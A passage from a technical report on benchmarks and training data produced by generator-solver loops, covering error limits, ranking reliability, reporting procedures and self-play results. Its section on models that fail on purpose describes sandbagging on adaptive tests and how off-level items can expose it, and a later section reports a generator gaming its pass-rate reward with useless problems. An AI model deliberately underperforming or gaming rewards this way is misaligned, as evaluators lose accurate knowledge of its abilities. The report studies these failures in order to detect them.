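Real training leaves some error rate ε. After three rounds, the vote's error is at most of the order of ε² if the starting data are similar enough to the questions of interest. If ε is 5%, ε² is 0.25%. More rounds may not help, because for any number of rounds there are cases where the error stays at or above ε²/8. Shirali and colleagues attribute this to forgetting. For example, if the data mix all batches equally, each batch makes up less than 5% of the data after 20 rounds, so a model with a 5% error rate could get a whole old batch wrong. A more complicated design with nine rounds reduces the error to the order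 of ε³.

These are worst cases, so the researchers also simulated the process on image classification and natural language inference. The error stopped falling well above zero, although zero was possible. This suggests that the limit also appears outside the worst cases, at least for the small models they used.

The three-round limit does not apply to a loop that builds tests. It concerns the error of models trained on the collected data, measured on a fixed population of questions, whereas a test builder wants to measure models on instances that keep getting harder. The proof does not imply that the fourth round of a test-building loop will produce useless instances.

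A more relevant result is that if the share of questions with random labels exceeds ε, these questions come to fill a substantial part of the data, because no model can learn them and people keep finding them among the failures. The faulty-instance formula describes the same effect without training. Forgetting also has a counterpart in testing, since a release made only from the latest failures can't show whether a new model has lost an older skill. This is another reason to keep some old instances.

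#### Scores and rankings

Hardt has since argued, in the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, that rankings are the most reliable product of benchmarks. One example is ImageNet, the image-recognition test that dominated the 2010s. Researchers built another dataset, ImageNot, from noisy web data and made it as different from ImageNet as possible except in size. When they trained the main models of that period on ImageNot from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. But accuracy does not carry over even between similar datasets.

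Hardt is less confident about rankings of language models. Developers train these models on different data, so a worse model may rank higher because its training prepared it better for the test. When a test combines many tasks, adding weak models to the comparison can also change the order of the best ones. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), Hardt considers benchmarks fundamentally broken but not beyond repair.

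In a loop, then, ranking models within one release needs less support than claiming progress between releases. Stanford AIMS Lab's *compass and certificate* suggests asking which property of a benchmark survives: the order of the models, the level of their scores, or the skill the test is meant to measure. Held-out models can support the order, but a claim that this year's model is two units better than last year's is about level and depends on the anchors. Neither kind of evidence shows that the test still measures the same skill.

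### Models that fail on purpose

All these estimates assume that the model is trying. Experiments have shown that language models can deliberately do worse on a test when they have a reason to, and Issues in Science and Technology's *Escaping AI’s Measurement Trap* (2026) criticises oversight based on benchmarks for failing to capture how models "perform for the test". An adaptive test is especially vulnerable to this because each deliberate failure brings an easier instance, so the run ends at the usual pass rate with a low estimate of ability and no obvious sign that the model was holding back.

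Including some instances far from the estimated level can expose a crude attempt to underperform on purpose. A model with an ability of 1 should pass 98% of instances at *b* = −3, so one that fails many of them either has an unusual weakness or isn't trying. This won't catch a model that consistently imitates a weaker one. An ability estimate from a loop is therefore better evidence that a model can do something than that it can't.

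### A procedure for reporting ability

*Measuring what Matters* (2025) recommends that benchmark builders prepare for contamination, compare models statistically and justify the claim that a test measures the intended skill. For a test that a loop keeps changing, the following steps add to the disclosures that the previous section recommends:

1. **Freeze the release.** When the loop stops, fix the instances, the critic and all limits on time, tokens and tools, and give the release a version number. If someone later corrects an instance, rescore every model and change the number.
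2. **Estimate the difficulties from fresh attempts.** Use several models that did not steer the loop, including at least one close to the level of the hardest instances.
3. **Link the release to the first one.** Publish the number of anchors, the size of the shift, and any anchors that were dropped, with the reason.
4. **Estimate the abilities with the difficulties held fixed.** If the shifts between old and new instances differ from model to model, give one ability per skill.
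5. **Give an interval for every ability and a range for every rank.** To calculate them, repeat the analysis on many random resamples of the instances, because resampling only the attempts ignores the luck of which instances the loop produced. Xu and colleagues did this 10,000 times and found that, on average, a model's possible ranks spanned about five of the 19 places.

The interval also depends on whether the models being compared took the same release. Suppose each model's ability estimate has a standard error of 0.20 and the link between two releases has a standard error of 0.25. If two models took the same release, the link error cancels out, and the difference between them has a 95% margin of about 0.55 units. If they took different releases, the margin is about 0.74. A gap of 0.6 units would therefore be clear evidence of a difference in ability only if both models took the same release.

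## Training on the instances the loop produces

A loop that writes test problems can also write training problems. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem, a program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The loop's critic can supply that score. The escalation rule also keeps the problems near the limit of what the model can solve, which matters because GRPO provides no learning signal on a problem that the model always passes or always fails. But practice on one generator's problems may raise a model's score on the next batch without improving it much at anything else, so higher scores after training may not show broader improvement.

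### Programming problems

In one experiment, *BenchEvolver* used the open model gpt-oss-20b as both generator and solver, then trained it on the problems it had written. The seeds came from 880 LiveCodeBench problems published before 2025. The loop used only seeds that the model solved in all five attempts, and it accepted a new problem only if the model's pass rate was lower than on the seed but above zero. This produced 586 evolved problems from 404 seeds. In training, the reward was 1 for a program that passed every hidden test, 0 for a wrong program, and −0.1 for an answer without code.

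The table shows pass rates in percent on three tests that the training did not use. Gemini-3-Flash wrote the problems in the last one.

| Training problems | LiveCodeBench v6 Hard (80 problems) | LiveCodeBench-Pro Easy (96) | Evolved by Gemini-3-Flash (35) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0 | 64.6 | 30.45 |
| 880 seeds | 45.1 | 70.8 | 33.66 |
| 586 evolved | 47.6 | 71.8 | 38.22 |
| Both | 48.7 | 72.9 | 37.32 |

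The evolved problems seem to have helped, and no stronger model wrote them. The size of the benefit is uncertain. The paper describes the combined set's gain on v6 Hard as 70.7% larger than the gain from seeds alone, but the difference is 3.6 points, or about three of the 80 problems. If the effect varies between test problems with a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error is 2.2 points, so the difference could be due to chance. Each condition had only two training runs. The scores also come from the best checkpoint on each test, which inflates every gain over the untrained model, though it should affect the three training sets about equally.

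The combined set has the most problems, but size can't explain why training on the 586 evolved problems worked better than training on the 880 seeds. A more likely reason is that many seeds were too easy to teach the model anything, since it had solved at least 404 of them in all five initial attempts. Other hard problems might have worked just as well, but the researchers didn't compare the evolved problems with human-written ones that had the same pass rate. They also ran only one round, so the trained model never wrote new problems for itself.

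*BenchEvolver* argues that the last test rules out familiarity with one generator's habits, because a different model wrote its problems. But both models worked in the same pipeline, so their problems may share a style. Training on evolved problems alone beat training on seeds by 4.6 points on this test, compared with 2.5 and 1.0 on the other two. Familiarity with a shared style would produce a larger gain on this test, though 4.6 points is less than two of its 35 problems.

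### Planning problems

Zhao and colleagues' loop starts from a planning task, such as a nurse roster, and draws one to three basic constraints, up to two medium ones and at most one hard one. Basic constraints include capacity and time limits, medium ones add aims such as fairness, and hard ones include recovering from disruptions. If the solver's plan passes every check, the loop keeps the task and makes medium and hard constraints more likely in the next draw. For example, if the three levels have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, multiplying them by 0.8, 1.2 and 1.2 gives 40%, 36% and 24%.

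The researchers trained Qwen-A3B-30B, the solver they had used when building their test, on 300 instances. For comparison, they trained it on a similar number of problems that professional annotators wrote from scratch. The table's first two rows give the percentage of plans that met every requirement on two outside travel-planning tests. The last row gives the average score on three instruction-following tests.

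| Test | Untrained | Human-written data | Generated, looser goals | Generated, definite best answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TravelPlanner | 28.85 | 33.86 | not reported | 46.86 |
| ChinaTravel | 50.92 | 52.41 | not reported | 58.36 |
| Instruction following | 38.74 | 41.81 | 39.49 | 45.80 |

An 18-point gain on TravelPlanner from 300 instances is large, and the loop did not produce that test. The human-written data raised the share of individual requirements that the model met on TravelPlanner from 80.8% to 89.0%, almost as much as the generated data, which raised it to 91.9%. The generated data's main advantage was therefore in getting whole plans right. On instruction following, most of the generated data's lead came from one test, Collie, where the score rose from 38.3% to 53.2%. On the other two tests, the average gains were 3.2 points for the generated data and 2.6 for the human-written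 data.

Zhao and colleagues had less success at first. An early batch of about 1,000 generated examples brought no clear gain and made the model worse at following general instructions. They suspect these problems accepted too many answers, so they favoured problems with a definite best answer in later batches. In the clinic example from the start of this report, six timetables are valid. Asking for C as early as possible, and then D as early as possible, leaves only the order A, C, D, B. Rewarding the model for reaching that order gives it a clearer target than rewarding it for meeting most of the rules.

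The comparison with looser goals supports this explanation, but only on the instruction-following tests. The travel results can't show whether definite answers were responsible, because the human-written problems differed in other ways, including structure and difficulty.

### Whether escalation itself helps

*RLVE* compares an escalating generator with the same generator at a fixed difficulty, which neither of the earlier experiments does. It has 400 problem types, each with its own range of difficulty levels. When the model passes at least 90% of its attempts at the top level, the top level rises by one, and the bottom of the range eventually rises too.

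The researchers first trained a model on sorting alone and on multiplication alone, using difficulty levels that either escalated or stayed within a fixed range. With a fixed range of 0 to 1, the model soon solved every problem and stopped learning, while a range of 0 to 100 consisted mostly of problems that were too hard. Escalation matched or beat a fixed range of 0 to 20 on new problems of the same type, even though those test problems also covered levels 0 to 20.

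They then trained four models on 256 problem types together and tested them on 50 other types. Escalation beat the fixed range of 0 to 20 for all four models. This is the best evidence that escalation helps, but the fixed range was a weak baseline. After 400 steps, the top levels under escalation were between 0 and 12, so much of the fixed range was too hard for the models. A narrower range might have done better. The practical advantage of escalation is that nobody has to choose a range in advance, when the right one is unknown and differs between problem types.

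Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *SCALER*, found a similar benefit with generators that a language model had derived from programming problems. Their rule is

next level = current level + β × (pass rate − target),

where β sets the step size. It works like the staircases described earlier and settles where the pass rate equals the target. When Xu and colleagues replaced it with random levels, the trained model's scores fell.

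Presenting the same problems in order of difficulty doesn't seem to help. In *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026) trained small models on arithmetic and logic problems from a fixed range of difficulty levels, ordered either randomly or from easy to hard, with the same number of updates. They tested the models on harder levels. On one type of arithmetic problem, training on levels 1 to 5 raised Llama 3.2 1B's accuracy at level 10 from 5% to 60% with random order and 63% with easy-to-hard order. Across models and tasks, the order made no consistent difference. Together with the *RLVE* results, this suggests that escalation helps by choosing problems at a useful level, and that the gradual increase in difficulty itself adds little.

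How hard training problems should be depends on the model. *MagicBeanStalk* (2026) took 15,470 problems that GPT-5-nano did not solve every time and gave them to gpt-oss-120b. Of these problems, 32.3% changed category (never, sometimes or always solved). In *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026), a model with 1.5 billion parameters learned more from the three easiest levels of a mathematics dataset than from all five. A random sample of all five levels, as large as the easy set, did not give the same benefit. Problems built to be hard for frontier models may therefore be poor training material for a small one.

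The variety of training problems matters as well as their difficulty. When *RLVE* increased the number of problem types from 1 to 4, 16 and then 256, performance on the 50 held-out types improved each time. One generator can produce unlimited problems of the same type, but these are a poor substitute for new types.

### Retraining the solver every round

Some systems repeat the cycle many times, training the solver and often the generator in each round. *BenchEvolver* describes Absolute Zero as training one model both to write coding puzzles and to solve them. Running the code confirms that a puzzle is valid and checks the answer, so the system avoids the majority-vote labels that cause problems in R-Zero.

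A problem with a correct answer may still not be useful for training. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, argue that most generator-solver loops reward the generator based only on the solver's pass rate. In a long run, the generator can earn this reward with needlessly complicated problems that teach the solver little. Their method, Self-Guided Self-Play, adds a third role, the guide, to discourage such problems.

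The goal is to prove as many as possible of 3,323 mathematical statements written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The generator, solver and guide all start as copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B. Each round has four steps:

1. For each statement that the solver has not yet proved, the generator writes a related but simpler one.
2. The solver makes eight attempts at every original and new statement, and Lean checks the proofs.
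3. The guide scores each new statement from 0 to 1 for how relevant it is to the original and how clearly the generator has formulated it.
4. The solver trains on its correct proofs of statements that it proved in at most half of its attempts. The generator trains on the reward (1 − *s*) × *g*, where *s* is the solver's pass rate and *g* is the guide's score.

The generator receives no reward for a statement the solver never proves, or for one among the easiest 30% of the batch. If the solver proves a statement in two of eight attempts and the statement has a guide score of 0.5, the generator receives a reward of 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375 before rescaling.

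Without the guide, more than 80% of the new statements eventually had conclusions of the form "this or that", compared with less than 10% of the originals. The conclusions also became nearly ten times as long. The solver had more problems to learn from but proved fewer of the originals. A loop can keep its pass rates in the desired range while its problems become useless.

Bailey and colleagues fitted a curve to the share of original statements proved so far and estimated that it would level off at 67.1% with the guide and 65.5% without it. Since these estimates can vary by about 1.1% depending on the data used for the fit, the guide probably has a real but small effect. Basing new statements on unproved ones seems to matter more, because a version with neither this step nor the guide did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning on the original statements. The full method levelled off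 7% higher than that baseline. Keeping the generator fixed also gave worse results, because the solver soon mastered the statements the generator could write.

Two of the comparisons are less impressive than they look. After 200 rounds, the small model had proved more of the original statements than a version with 671 billion parameters, but it had made about 1,600 attempts at each statement and trained on its successes, while the larger version had made only four attempts at each. The researchers also report that their method proved almost 10% of the 1,346 statements that ordinary reinforcement learning never proved. Ordinary reinforcement learning scores zero on these statements by definition, and a second run of it might have proved some of them too.

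Counting proofs of the original statements is reasonable if the aim is to prove those statements. It doesn't measure how well the trained model would do on new theorems, because the solver was trained on the same statements it was scored on.

### Separating ability from familiarity

Training on these instances can teach a model skills that carry over to other problems, such as checking its work or using a general algorithm. It can also teach the model the generator's answer format, recurring tricks and typical problem structures. Both kinds of learning raise the model's score on new instances from the same generator.

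An agent can improve much more on the task families it practised than on others. *Rollout-Time Intervention* (2026) trained an agent on variants of 20 task families from Claw-Eval, an agent benchmark, then tested it on the full suite of 199 tasks. On the 179 tasks from other families, its pass rate rose from 54.3% to 62.9%. The full-suite averages imply that it rose from about 26% to about 86% on the 20 tasks from the practised families. In Rasch units, which allow for the different starting points, these gains are roughly 0.4 and 2.8. The paper warns against treating the smaller gain as weak transfer, and that gain is useful. But results from the 20 practised families alone would greatly overstate the agent's general improvement.

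Gains can carry over to new families without a sharp drop, and how much a family differs from those used in training matters more than whether it is new. *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026), which trains agents in generated environments with hidden rules, reports average score gains of 0.56 on the training families and 0.63 on similar new ones. The gains fell to 0.24 and 0.16 on two groups that changed the structure of the decisions or restricted how the agent could explore.

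Changing only the difficulty can also show that a model's skill is narrow. In *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026), one model trained on small grids scored 44.2 points lower on large grids than on small ones. After training on large grids, the gap between familiar and unfamiliar sizes was 13.6 points. *Reasoning Core* also found that tasks a small model had fully mastered transferred no better to other tests than tasks on which it had made partial progress, perhaps because some tasks allow only a narrow range of answers.

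### What to hold back

The builder should decide what to hold back before the training starts. *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026) is a good model. It tests on the hardest level of the 13 task types used in training, on unseen types from the same collection, and on outside benchmarks. A loop can add instances from another generator:

| Held-out test | What a gain suggests | What could still explain it |
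|---|---|---|
| New instances, same settings | the model did not just memorise answers | practice with the problem type |
| Same problem types, harder settings | the skill extends to larger problems | practice with the problem type |
| Other problem types, same generator | the skill extends to other tasks | familiarity with the generator's style |
| Another generator | the skill does not depend on one generator | shared prompts, seeds or checking methods |
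| Outside tests | the model has improved more broadly | leaked questions or similar training data |

The builder should divide the seeds into training and test sets first, then run the loop separately on each set. If the finished instances are split at random instead, two problems evolved from the same seed can end up in different sets, and both may need the same idea. *BenchEvolver* would also need a separate global memory for each set, because the generator uses that memory to see which ideas worked on other seeds.

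The builder should use fresh attempts to measure the model's score before training. Otherwise, they could credit training with recovery from a drop that was due to chance, such as the 27-point drop in the earlier example. The builder should also choose the checkpoint using a separate set of problems, not the final test.

Another option when comparing models is to give them all the same chance to practise first. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* warns that ordinary fine-tuning makes the comparison depend heavily on the training data, so it uses reinforcement learning without a separate training set.

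For a public ranking, it is safest to freeze the models before generating the test. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) proposes a similar rule for a sealed exam, in which developers submit a final model before they see the tasks. With a loop, the generator also has to stay private, because a developer with a copy can produce unlimited practice problems, and a search for leaked test questions would find nothing.
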